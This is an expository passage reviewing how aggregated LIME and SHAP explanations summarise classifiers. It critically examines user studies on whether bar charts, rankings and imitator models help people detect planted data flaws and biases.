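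The team concluded that the model using only drugs was more useful, despite its lower AUC. The grouped explanations exposed the leak, which the AUC had hidden because the leak raised the score. But the doctor and the machine-learning expert were co-authors who had helped build the system, and there was no control condition. They might also have found the leak from a plain list of the most important features.

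### Two models of house prices

Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018), in *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, tested the idea with 100 people and a bias known in advance. Participants saw two models, each with its own dataset, that predicted whether a house had a high or low price from features such as its living area. One model was 81.959% accurate and the other 88.325%.

The participants' comments show what was wrong with the biased model. One wrote that "larger houses are valued lower than others which are smaller". Several also described the biased model as the more accurate of the two, so it must have been the one that scored 88.325%. As in the newsgroup test, the more accurate model was the wrong one to choose.

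Participants saw the data in either tables or histograms, with or without explanations, which made four conditions with 25 people in each. The tables showed houses individually, while the histograms combined many houses and split them by true price, predicted price and whether the prediction was correct.

Each cell of the histogram display showed how one of these groups of houses was distributed across the values of one feature. When explanations were included, the cell could also show how important the feature was to the model's predictions, and the features could be sorted from most to least important.

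This invented example shows how such a cell could reveal the bias. Each figure is the share of the houses predicted to have a high price that fall into that size band.

| Living area | Sound model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Large | 60% | 10% |

Anyone who expects large houses to cost more can see from the living areas and predicted prices that the second column is reversed, without an explanation of any prediction. Feature importance can help by drawing attention to living area among the other features. Krause and colleagues deliberately chose a bias that people could find in all four conditions.

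Participants saw the models in random order. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on whether its predictions made sense, how accurate it was and how much they trusted it, then wrote why they did or didn't trust it. At the end they chose the model they preferred and explained their choice. The trust measure was the share of people who preferred the unbiased model.

The other measure was whether people detected the bias. None of the questions mentioned a bias, so people could only report one in their written answers. This tests whether people notice a problem without being told to look for one, which is closer to ordinary use than a direct question. But the result depends on how strictly the researchers judged those answers, and their slides don't give a scoring rule.

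The slides also list "Correctly identified more accurate model" as part of the study design, apparently as a requirement for inclusion. If so, everyone counted in the results knew which model was more accurate. This makes the preferences easier to interpret, but it could have made the groups less comparable if one display made accuracy easier to judge than another.

### Working out who found the bias

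The slides list p-values of 0.0477 and 0.0982 for trust, and 0.0359 and 0.0311 for bias detection, but not the groups being compared. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays made no difference.

It is possible to work backwards from these values, because with only 25 people in a group there are few results that could have produced them. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of people who found the bias as fixed and calculates how often a random split into two groups would be at least as uneven. If 12 people found it in one group and 5 in another, the one-sided test, which only counts differences in one direction, gives

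$$p = \sum_{k=12}^{17} \frac{\binom{25}{k}\binom{25}{17-k}}{\binom{50}{17}} = 0.0359.$$

The same test reproduces the other three values exactly. The results charts only go up to 40% for trust and 50% for detection, and within those limits no other pair of counts gives the same values.

| Measure | People out of 25 | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the unbiased model | 9 and 3 | 0.0477 | 0.095 |
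| Preferred the unbiased model | 9 and 4 | 0.0982 | 0.196 |
| Found the bias | 12 and 5 | 0.0359 | 0.072 |
| Found the bias | 11 and 4 | 0.0311 | 0.062 |

The four detection counts are all different, so each must belong to one of the four groups, and the researchers' conclusions help to match them. They say that aggregated explanations did significantly better than individual ones, so the count must be 11 or 12 for the histogram with explanations and 4 or 5 for the table with explanations. They also say that individual explanations may have hurt performance, which only makes sense if the plain table did well. That leaves a low count for the plain histogram.

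The most likely arrangement is this:

| Found the bias | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 11 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Histogram | 5 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

On this reading, the 0.0359 compares the two histograms and the 0.0311 compares the two tables. This fits the slides, where only the first result is described as a "significant improvement". In the second, adding explanations made things worse. The 4 and the 5 could be swapped, but that would make little difference.

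This also explains a slide headed "Similar performance!", which almost certainly compares the plain table with the histogram with explanations. On the next slide, the researchers argue that histograms work better for larger datasets and more complex errors, while people reading a table have to extrapolate. They would have had little need to make that argument if people had clearly done better with the histogram.

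For trust, the 9 probably belongs to the histogram with explanations, and the 3 and 4 to the table with explanations and the plain histogram. The p-values don't give a figure for the plain table, but it can be estimated. The slides report that a quarter of the 32 people who found the bias, or 8, didn't change their minds about which model to trust, so the other 24 presumably preferred the unbiased model. If nobody preferred it without finding the bias, subtracting the 9, 3 and 4 from 24 leaves 8 for the plain table, one fewer than for the histogram with explanations.

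### Did the histogram beat the plain table?

The explained histogram did not clearly help people find the bias. Twelve people found it with the histogram and 11 with the plain table, a difference of four percentage points. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval runs from about 24 points worse to 32 points better with the histogram, so the study can't rule out a large advantage for either display.

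Krause and colleagues write in their summary that aggregated explanations have "a significant impact on users' ability to detect biases in data". They base this on a comparison with individual explanations, which led only 4 or 5 people to find the bias. That comparison doesn't show that aggregated explanations are worth having, because people did about as well with no explanations as with aggregated ones.

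The p-values are also weaker evidence than they look. Three of the four are below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but none would be if the tests were two-sided. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researchers decided beforehand that only an improvement would count, but that can't justify using one for a fall from 11 to 4. Running four tests also makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. The standard correction divides the cut-off by four, to 0.0125, and none of the one-sided values is below that.

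A single chi-squared test of all four detection counts still gives some sign that the displays made a difference, with a p-value of about 0.03. The pattern is strange, though, because explanations raised detection with the histogram and lowered it with the table. Another study with much larger groups would need to repeat this result before anyone relied on it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% requires more than 90 people per group.

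Still, individual explanations could plausibly do harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Adding explanations to a table of houses might have had the same effect, by giving people more to read and less time to notice the odd prices.

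Krause and colleagues have a fair point about scale. The bias they introduced affected a familiar feature and was visible in ordinary rows of data, which made it easier to find in a table. A flaw that affected one house in a hundred would be much harder to find by reading rows, and a histogram that separated correct from incorrect predictions might reveal it. But this study didn't test whether histograms have an advantage on harder problems.

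The researchers called the paper a work in progress and planned more targeted studies, including some with expert users. They presented it at a workshop that, according to ACM SIGKDD (2018), accepted 13 of 20 submissions. Krause's own list of publications, which runs to 2024, doesn't include a fuller version of the paper.

### Finding the bias and trusting the model anyway

The participants' comments suggest why eight people found the bias but kept their preference. One reasoned that the data must be "more trustworthy than my common sense". Another thought the results were odd but suggested that "this is just an atypical property market". Krause and colleagues concluded that people trust accuracy too much. Later experiments tested this claim by changing the accuracy figures people saw.

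These participants may not have been careless. If large houses really were cheaper in some town, a model that had learned this would be right, and its high accuracy would be evidence in its favour. They couldn't tell from the display whether the market was unusual or the data was faulty. The hospital team had also found something odd in a model with a better score, but they could explain why the score was misleading because they knew when doctors recorded a diagnosis.

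## Ranking words across a whole text classifier: the GALE experiments

The house-price models used a handful of familiar features, but a text classifier can use thousands of words, so an overview has to rank them and show only the top of the list. SP-LIME includes such a ranking because it scores every word before choosing which explanations to show. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the chosen explanations helped people, but they didn't test the scores. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) asked whether the highest-scoring words are the ones that most affect the model's predictions. They compared SP-LIME's score with two alternatives, under the name GALE.

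### Three ways to score a word

All three rules start from an explanation matrix of LIME attributions, where $W_{ij}$ is the attribution of word $j$ in document $i$. The first rule is SP-LIME's score, $I_j^{\text{LIME}} = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$, which van der Linden and colleagues call LIME importance. It assumes that a larger attribution means a larger effect on the model, even when the attributions come from different documents. It also assumes that more frequent words have more effect, which is doubtful for text because words like "the" occur almost everywhere.

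Average importance drops the second assumption. It divides a word's total by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero attribution:

$$I_j^{\text{Avg}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |W_{ij}|}{\sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\neq 0} 1}$$

The new assumption is that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If "orbit" matters a lot in posts about space but hardly at all in others, the other posts lower its average importance.

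Homogeneity-weighted importance favours words whose influence is concentrated in one class. It first works out what share of word $j$'s importance falls in each class $c$, then measures how spread out those shares are:

$$p_{cj} = \frac{I_{cj}}{\sum_{k \in L} I_{kj}}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_{c \in L} p_{cj} \log p_{cj}$$

Here $L$ is the set of classes, and $I_{cj}$ is the word's LIME importance worked out only from the documents that the model puts in class $c$. The entropy $H_j$ is zero if all of the word's importance falls in one class, and highest if it is spread evenly over all of them. The rule then reduces the LIME importance of words with high entropy:

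$$I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

$H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

In this invented example, "the" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, while "awful" and "mouldy" appear only in negative ones.

| Word | Attribution in each review | Reviews | LIME importance | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
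|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.01 | 400 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| awful | 0.50 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| mouldy | 0.60 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

LIME importance ranks "the" first, although the word barely affects any review. The average ranks "awful" above "the", but ranks "mouldy" first based on a single review. The homogeneity-weighted score ranks "awful" first.

None of the rules addresses the assumption that attributions from different documents are comparable. An attribution's size depends partly on how many words the explanation contains and on the probability the explanation is fitted to match, so an attribution of 0.3 may mean something different in a four-word review than in a long post.

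### Testing a ranking by deleting words

Nobody has a list of the words that truly matter to a neural network, so van der Linden and colleagues tested each ranking by deleting words. They adapted a metric for local explanations called the area over the perturbation curve. It works like this:

1. Rank all the words in the test documents by one of the three scores.
2. In each document, delete whichever of its words ranks highest, and record how far the model's probability for its original prediction falls.
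3. Delete the document's next-highest word, and continue until $K$ words are gone.
4. Average the falls over all the steps and all the documents.

In symbols,

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x_i^0) - f(x_i^k) \right\rangle_{i},$$

where $x_i^k$ is document $i$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words, $f$ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and the angle brackets mean an average over documents.

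Suppose a model gives "the service was awful" a 90% probability of being negative. One ranking puts "awful" first and "service" second, and deleting them in that order lowers the probability to 50% and then 45%. The score is the average fall from the original probability, counting 0 for the unaltered text, so it is the average of 0, 0.40 and 0.45, or 0.28. Another ranking puts "the" first and "awful" second, and deleting them lowers the probability to 89% and then 49%. Its score is only 0.14 because deleting "the" barely changes the probability.

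A good ranking gives a high curve that rises steeply over the first few deletions. The baseline for comparison deletes words in random order.

### Results on reviews and newsgroup posts

The first task was to classify 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes a text one word at a time, and it was 85% accurate. The second task was to sort the roughly 20,000 posts in 20 Newsgroups into 20 topics. The classifier was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, and it was about 75% accurate. The researchers explained every document in each test set with LIME, then deleted up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post.

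LIME importance did only slightly better than random deletion on both tasks. Its curve started no steeper than the baseline's, so the words it ranked highest mattered no more than words picked at random. The other two rules clearly beat it using the same attributions, so the local explanations contained enough information for a much better ranking, and the fault was in the aggregation.

Average importance did slightly better than the homogeneity-weighted score on the sentiment task, but did worse on the newsgroups, by a larger margin. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest this is because the newsgroups have more classes. When there are only two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so each explanation covers both. With 20, an explanation covers only the predicted class, and a word that matters for one topic gets low attributions in posts about the others.

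The top words for each topic are consistent with the scores. The lists from LIME importance included punctuation and common words, often the same ones for several topics. The average gave more meaningful words but clearly separated only a minority of the topics, while the homogeneity-weighted score separated most of them.

These results weaken the case for SP-LIME's coverage score, which counts a word like "the" as valuable to show. The problem may be smaller in practice, because SP-LIME usually limits each explanation to a few words, and "the" will rarely be among them. Van der Linden and colleagues planned a user study but didn't test any of the rankings on people.

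### A different metric, a different winner

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* reports a second test of the three rules, mainly on DeBERTa, a much larger language model. The test used two collections of tweets and two of Amazon reviews, with local explanations from Anchor instead of LIME. Anchor marks a word as an anchor if the prediction nearly always stays the same when that word is kept and others are changed. A word's average score is then the share of its occurrences that are anchors.

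This time the average did worst. The other two rules did about equally well, because most anchors appeared in only one class and the entropy term made little difference.

The main reason is probably that the metric changed. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words in each document, whatever their overall rank. The newer test deletes only words in the global top 20, so a document containing none of them stays unchanged. A word like "mouldy" that affects only one review does little harm under the first metric, but under the second it takes up one of the 20 places without changing any other review. The top words by average for one set of toy reviews included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths".

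The second metric better reflects what people need from an overview, because they read only the top of the list. The first better tests whether the whole ranking is correct.

The same paper proposes another rule, based on a simple probability model. With its default setting, the rule doubles a word's share of all anchors and subtracts its share of all non-anchor words. If "the" makes up 4% of the anchors and 6% of the non-anchor words, it scores 2. If "broke" makes up 2% of the anchors and 0.1% of the non-anchor words, it scores 3.9 and ranks higher, although it is an anchor half as often.

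The new rule scored about the same as the square-root rule on the deletion metric. The researchers prefer it because its lists contain fewer words like "my" and "it". That is reasonable if common words are noise, but they are sometimes spurious features, which a rule designed to remove them could hide. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), for example, a classifier trained to spot fake hotel reviews seemed to treat "My" as a sign of a fake.

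The researchers also tested some of the new rule's top words. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews of the opposite class lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%. The drop was only 8% when "usual" replaced "small". This shows that "small" matters to the model, but the researchers wrote the sentences by hand and didn't test top words from the other rules.

Word frequency may explain much of the disagreement between the rules. Zokaitytė (2025) compared them on tabular data about diabetes, credit and forests in a Lithuanian master's thesis, *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas*. In a table, every feature has a value in every row, so dividing by the number of occurrences doesn't affect the ranking, and the average and the square root rank the features identically.

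Zokaitytė also compared the rankings with a known answer, the coefficients of a logistic regression model. On the two-class diabetes data, the rank correlation was 0.97 for the average and 0.47 for the homogeneity-weighted score. On the seven-class forest data, it was 0.32 for the average and 0.39 for the weighted score. This fits the GALE finding that the entropy term helps more when there are many classes.

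Another option is to make several rankings. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, studied a classifier that detects chatbots posing as customers. They grouped phrases by what the customer was doing, such as stating a destination, and ranked the phrases within each group using attributions from a method related to SHAP. On two datasets and with two aggregation rules, the grouped rankings scored higher on the deletion metric than a single global ranking. Part of that advantage may arise simply because a list chosen to suit a message is more likely to contain words from it.

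Yuan and colleagues also showed 13 people four examples each. In 69% of the answers, they preferred the new explanations to a plain list of attributions. But the new explanations also described the result in ordinary sentences, so the preference may have had little to do with the rankings.

### Can people use global word weights?

Arora and colleagues came closer to testing whether global information about words helps people understand a classifier. Their models sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People get only about 60% right on this task, so participants had few ideas about which words should matter. The main model, a neural language model called BERT, was 89.8% accurate.

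The study had 173 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 25 in each group. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training ones. For each review, they guessed the model's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's confidence updated as they typed. Explanations appeared only during training, so the test measured what people had learned from them.

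Two groups saw local explanations of BERT as highlighted words, one from LIME and one from Integrated Gradients. Two others saw highlights from a global imitator, a simple linear model trained to reproduce BERT's predictions on 13,700 additional hotel reviews. The imitator agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One of the two imitator groups also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. A control group saw no explanations.

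These are the results for BERT on the test reviews:

| Explanation during training | Predictions flipped | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Imitator's highlights | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Imitator's highlights and word list | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Neither local method helped people on the test reviews. After allowing for differences between sets of reviews, the imitator's highlights and word list together raised the share of flipped predictions by 18.7 percentage points over the control group, with a 95% interval from 10.8 to 26.6. The highlights alone raised it by 7.3 points, and the interval included zero.

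For their first edit to a review, participants in the LIME group replaced one of the top 20% of highlighted words 67% of the time, so they hadn't ignored the explanations. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by the imitator or Integrated Gradients. Even during training, when the highlights were visible, the LIME group flipped no more predictions than the control group.

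The imitator also gives a word the same weight in every review, which probably makes it easier to learn. LIME can give a word different attributions in different reviews, so its users have to work out the general pattern themselves. The word list showed people the general pattern, and about 18% of the words they inserted during the test came from the list.

No explanation made people significantly better at guessing the model's predictions. In the BERT groups, participants were right between 56% and 61% of the time. They had learned some words that push the model's predictions one way or the other, but not how it weighs a whole review. The study didn't ask them to name a flaw in the model, so it didn't measure bias detection.

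### Imitators and aggregates

A global imitator and an aggregate of LIME explanations can both produce a list of important words. The imitator learns from the model's predictions on many ordinary documents, while the aggregate combines LIME explanations, each derived from altered copies of a single document.

The imitator makes its own predictions, so researchers can check how often they match the original model's. Van der Linden and colleagues needed a deletion test because a list of average attributions makes no predictions to compare.

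However, an imitator can give weight to words that don't affect the model's predictions. Suppose BERT's predictions depend on "husband", and "husband" nearly always appears with "anniversary". A linear model trained on those predictions may divide the weight between the two words. LIME deletes them separately, so it is more likely to show that only "husband" matters. This is important when looking for a spurious feature, because the list should include the feature itself and not a word that usually appears with it.

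A single simple model can also miss behaviour that varies across the data. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) compared global imitators with sets of local models on medical data. In tests with several classes, the global imitators matched about 70% of the original model's predictions. The sets of local models reached 90%, but covered only 40–50% of the data. *ExplainReduce* (2025) reports a similar problem on census data, where a single linear model came close enough to the original for only about 60% of people.

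Arora's imitator did better than that, but its predictions still differed from BERT's on about one review in eight, so it could easily miss a rule that affects only a few reviews. The study also can't show that an imitator is more useful than an aggregate, because no participant saw an aggregated list. A fair comparison would have given another group the top 40 words from an average of LIME attributions.

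## Averaged SHAP values: what the bar chart shows and hides

GALE aggregated LIME attributions for words. For tables of data, such as medical records or census returns, people more often average SHAP attributions and draw the result as a bar chart. Each feature gets one bar, whose length is the feature's mean absolute attribution:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|$$

The *bar plot* documentation for the SHAP software package defines the global importance of feature $j$ as the mean of $|\phi_{ij}|$ over all $n$ instances, where $\phi_{ij}$ is the feature's attribution for instance $i$. A bar of 0.20 means that the feature moves the model's output by 0.20 on average, up or down.

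In this invented example, a model scores 100 people on how likely they are to have a high income.

| Feature | Attributions | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.20 for 50 people, −0.20 for 50 | 0.200 |
| Capital gain | +4.90 for 2 people, −0.10 for 98 | 0.196 |
| Hours worked | +0.40 for 20 people, −0.10 for 80 | 0.160 |

The bars for age and capital gain are almost the same length, but age shifts everyone's score a little, while capital gain hardly matters for 98 of the 100 people and overwhelms every other feature for the other two.

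The order of two such similar bars may also be due to chance, because software often estimates SHAP attributions by random sampling and a second run could reverse the order. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests of whether the top few places in a ranking are stable enough to report.

### From bars to dots

A beeswarm plot shows every attribution. Each feature has a row with one dot per instance, placed to the right of zero if the feature raised the prediction and to the left if it lowered it. Dots pile up where many instances have similar attributions, and each dot's colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. In the example, the row for capital gain would have a thick clump just left of zero and two dots far to the right. The bar chart shows only the average distance of the dots from zero for each feature.

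*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) compared the bar chart and the beeswarm plot for a model of the risk of death. The data came from about 14,400 people in an American health survey that began in the 1970s. Blood protein had a short bar in the bar chart, so a reader would probably have ignored it. In the beeswarm plot, its row had a long tail of dots to the right, because high blood protein greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people.

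A beeswarm plot can still hide a rare effect if it has too many rows to read. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the plot sorts its rows by mean absolute attribution, which favours features with a moderate effect on many people over those with a large effect on a few. A reader who stops after ten rows may miss a feature in the fortieth that has a large effect on a few people. The software can sort by the largest absolute attribution instead.

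The bar chart also leaves out direction. Sometimes a feature has no single direction to show, as Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove with a model of two independent features:

$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\,\big(X_1^2 - E[X_1^2]\big) + c\,X_2$$

$X_1$ might be body temperature measured from its normal value, where both extremes are dangerous. If both features follow a standard normal distribution and $a = c = 1$, their mean absolute attributions are about 0.97 and 0.80, so $X_1$ has the longer bar. But the best-fitting straight line through the model's outputs has zero slope for $X_1$, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. A reader who assumed that a higher $X_1$ always meant a higher output would be wrong half the time.

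Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the bar chart with a table. It lists each top feature's mean absolute attribution alongside the feature's coefficient, with a confidence interval, from a linear model fitted to the black box's outputs. It also reports how closely the linear model matches the black box. A coefficient near zero next to a large attribution indicates that the feature has no simple direction of effect, but doesn't show what the pattern is.

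A dependence plot does reveal it. The plot covers one feature and has one dot per instance, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. For $X_1$, the dots would form a U.

If the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, everyone with the same value of a feature gets the same attribution for it, and the dots form a thin curve. A wide vertical spread means that the feature's effect depends on other features. In the mortality model, people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 had quite different attributions for it, partly because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

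Averaging loses some of this information in language models as well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP attributions with the measured effects of a language model's internal features on its output. Attributions computed for a particular text predicted the direction of those effects better than averaged attributions did. They were no better at ranking the features active in that text by strength, so averaging mainly lost information about direction.

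### Swapped operating rooms

Lundberg and colleagues also used plots of attributions to find an error they had introduced on purpose. They trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would last, then ran it on the next three years of records to simulate deployment. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, a mistake that can happen when someone changes a database.

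They explained the model's loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction was, instead of the prediction itself. SHAP can divide a loss among the features just as it divides a prediction. A negative attribution means that knowing the feature made the prediction more accurate, and a positive one means that it made the prediction less accurate. Plotting these attributions in date order shows when a feature stops improving the predictions.

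The swap was not visible in the model's total loss, because the swap affected only procedures in two rooms and the total varied a good deal anyway. But in the plot for room 6, the attributions clearly changed when the swap began.

Ordinary attributions might not have revealed the error. The model still treated "room 6" exactly as before, so if the two rooms were about equally busy, the feature's mean absolute attribution would have barely changed. But the room labels were now wrong, which affects the loss.

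The same plots led the researchers to two problems they hadn't planted. A feature for general anaesthesia caused a burst of errors soon after the simulated launch, which they traced to a temporary fault in how the hospital had configured its electronic records. A feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, helped the model at first but gradually began to harm it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment for that condition took.

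Finding two real faults is good evidence that the plots are useful. But the method needs the true outcome of every procedure, so it can't check a prediction until the result is known. The researchers also knew which room to look at. They didn't test whether someone unaware of the swap would have found the right plot in a model with more than 2,000 features.

### Four rankings instead of one

For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten people who built models in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. Nine had used SHAP. The researchers didn't set out to study global rankings, but all ten said they relied on rankings by mean absolute attribution, the kind the bar chart shows, somewhere in their work. They used them to check that a model's top features made sense, to decide which features to study further and to explain the model to colleagues.

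They knew the ranking had faults. One called it a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some pointed out that it undervalues features that are rarely present but matter a lot when they are.

Okeson and colleagues tried three other ways to summarise a column of attributions. The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attributions. The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out the extremes. The third is the share of instances in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions. The invented income model has only three features, so this table shows how often each has the largest. This assumes that the two people with large capital gains are not among the 20 with high attributions for hours worked.

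| Feature | Mean absolute | Range | Typical range | Ranked first for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 78 people |
| Capital gain | 0.196 | 5.00 | 0 | 2 people |
| Hours worked | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 people |

Capital gain has by far the largest range but a typical range of zero, so its effect must come from a few extreme cases. Hours worked has the shortest bar but the largest typical range, which suggests it matters for a sizeable group of people.

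The researchers found similar disagreements in real data. Their first model used the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain had a higher mean absolute attribution than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

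The second model used data from NHANES, an American health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore affected predictions for a substantial group of people, while the red cell count may have affected them for only a few outliers.

Seven of the ten practitioners came back for a second study. Each spent about an hour with one of the two models. They first saw the usual bar chart, then all four rankings, and both times they described what the model had learned and how they would debug it.

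Five of the seven looked for features whose rank changed from one chart to another and tried to explain the change. One concluded that outliers had pushed capital gain into the top three. Another looked into the ranking of diastolic blood pressure and found a real flaw in the data that nobody had planted. Some patients had readings below 20, which are so low that the values must have been missing or mistyped.

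Seeing several rankings also made people less certain. One participant said, "I'm not sure which one to trust". Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect because they thought the single bar chart made people overconfident.

Greater uncertainty is an improvement only if people had been too sure before, and the study didn't measure whether their new answers were more accurate. Everyone saw the single ranking first, and being asked the same questions twice can itself make people less confident. A group that saw the single ranking twice would have shown how much of the change came from the extra rankings.

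The participants had beeswarm and dependence plots from the start, so they could already have seen the outliers. Most looked closely at only three to five features near the top of the bar chart. One said the extra rankings contained similar information to the beeswarm plot but were much easier to read. Several worried that comparing four charts would take too long in an ordinary working day.

### Data scientists who missed planted flaws

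In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) had already tested whether people using these tools notice flaws. They altered the Adult dataset to include common data problems, trained models on it and gave them to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature so people can inspect the curves directly. Both tools came with a global bar chart, a plot for each feature and explanations of single predictions.

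The researchers planted four flaws in the data:

| Planted flaw | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Federal government jobs split between three names | 1 of 11 |

That is 11 detections out of a possible 44, even though the researchers asked about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish to test further, as a detection. Participants did much better on two questions that didn't depend on a planted flaw. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve the model.

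The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the plot for age. Some participants noticed the spike and explained it away. One ran a statistical test on the altered data, found the same pattern and wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The test could only confirm that the model had learned the pattern in the data. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

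The bar chart makes one flaw, the duplicated education feature, harder to see. If education has a mean absolute attribution of 0.60 and the model divides its reliance equally between two identical copies, each copy gets a bar of 0.30 and falls below a feature with a bar of 0.40. Retraining the model can also change this split. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that rankings by mean absolute SHAP can reverse between retrained models when features are strongly correlated. Explanations of single predictions are at least as unstable on average, so going back to them doesn't solve the problem.

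Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the other group and were no more likely to mention a suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for deployment.

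When asked what the score on the global bar chart represented, only 1.9% of participants described it accurately, and another 1.9% were partly accurate. About half repeated the axis title, and nearly all the rest were wrong, often because they mistook the score for the model's prediction. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were more cautious about deployment. Participants who used the GAM also read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

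Neither study had a control condition without a tool, so they can't show that the charts made people worse at finding flaws. Data scientists who had only the dataset might have missed even more. The studies do show that experienced people can overlook a flaw that is visible in a chart designed to reveal it.

A more detailed chart may not be enough to fix this. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik (2021) built an interface for a loan model that replaced the single average with box plots, one for each value of each feature, and added explanations in words. A wider box meant that the value's effect on predictions varied more. He asked 16 people to explore the interface for 10 to 15 minutes and then predict the model's output for six loan requests. Six participants did worse than random guessing. Only six of the 16 said they knew how to read a box plot. The study also had no comparison group, so a plain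 bar chart might have produced better or worse results.

### A bar of zero for a feature the model uses

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found a case where the hidden information isn't anywhere in the explanation matrix, unlike in the earlier examples. They asked whether a feature with a mean absolute attribution of zero can be ignored. Scientists often use these averages to choose what to study. For example, one team kept the top 4 of 32 features in a model of wastewater treatment, and another kept the top 20 of 48 in a model of ageing.

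Their counterexample has two features, and all the data lies on a ring in the plane. The model's output depends on feature 1, because two points on the ring with the same value of feature 2 can get different outputs. Yet the attribution for feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring, so its bar has no length, its dots in the beeswarm plot all sit at zero, and its dependence plot is a flat line.

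This can happen because SHAP queries the model on inputs that never occur. With two features, the attribution for feature 1 is

$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1,x_2) - E f(X_1,x_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E f(x_1,X_2) - E f(X_1,X_2)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of learning feature 1 when feature 2 is already known, and the second is the effect when feature 2 is unknown. To calculate $E f(X_1,x_2)$, SHAP keeps the instance's value of feature 2 and takes values of feature 1 from the rest of the data. If the data form a ring of radius 1 centred on the origin, giving the top point, (0, 1), the first coordinate of the rightmost point, (1, 0), produces (1, 1), outside the ring. Giving (1, 0) the first coordinate of (0, 1) produces (0, 0), at the ring's centre.

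No real instance is at either place, so testing the model on real data doesn't reveal its outputs there, but those outputs still enter the averages. If learning feature 1 raises the output by 0.2 when feature 2 is known and lowers it by 0.2 when feature 2 is unknown, feature 1's attribution is zero. In the counterexample, the two effects cancel this way all around the ring.

Real tables have similar gaps. A dataset may contain 20-year-olds and people with 30 years of work experience, but nobody who is both. The most widely used form of SHAP still runs the model on that impossible combination.

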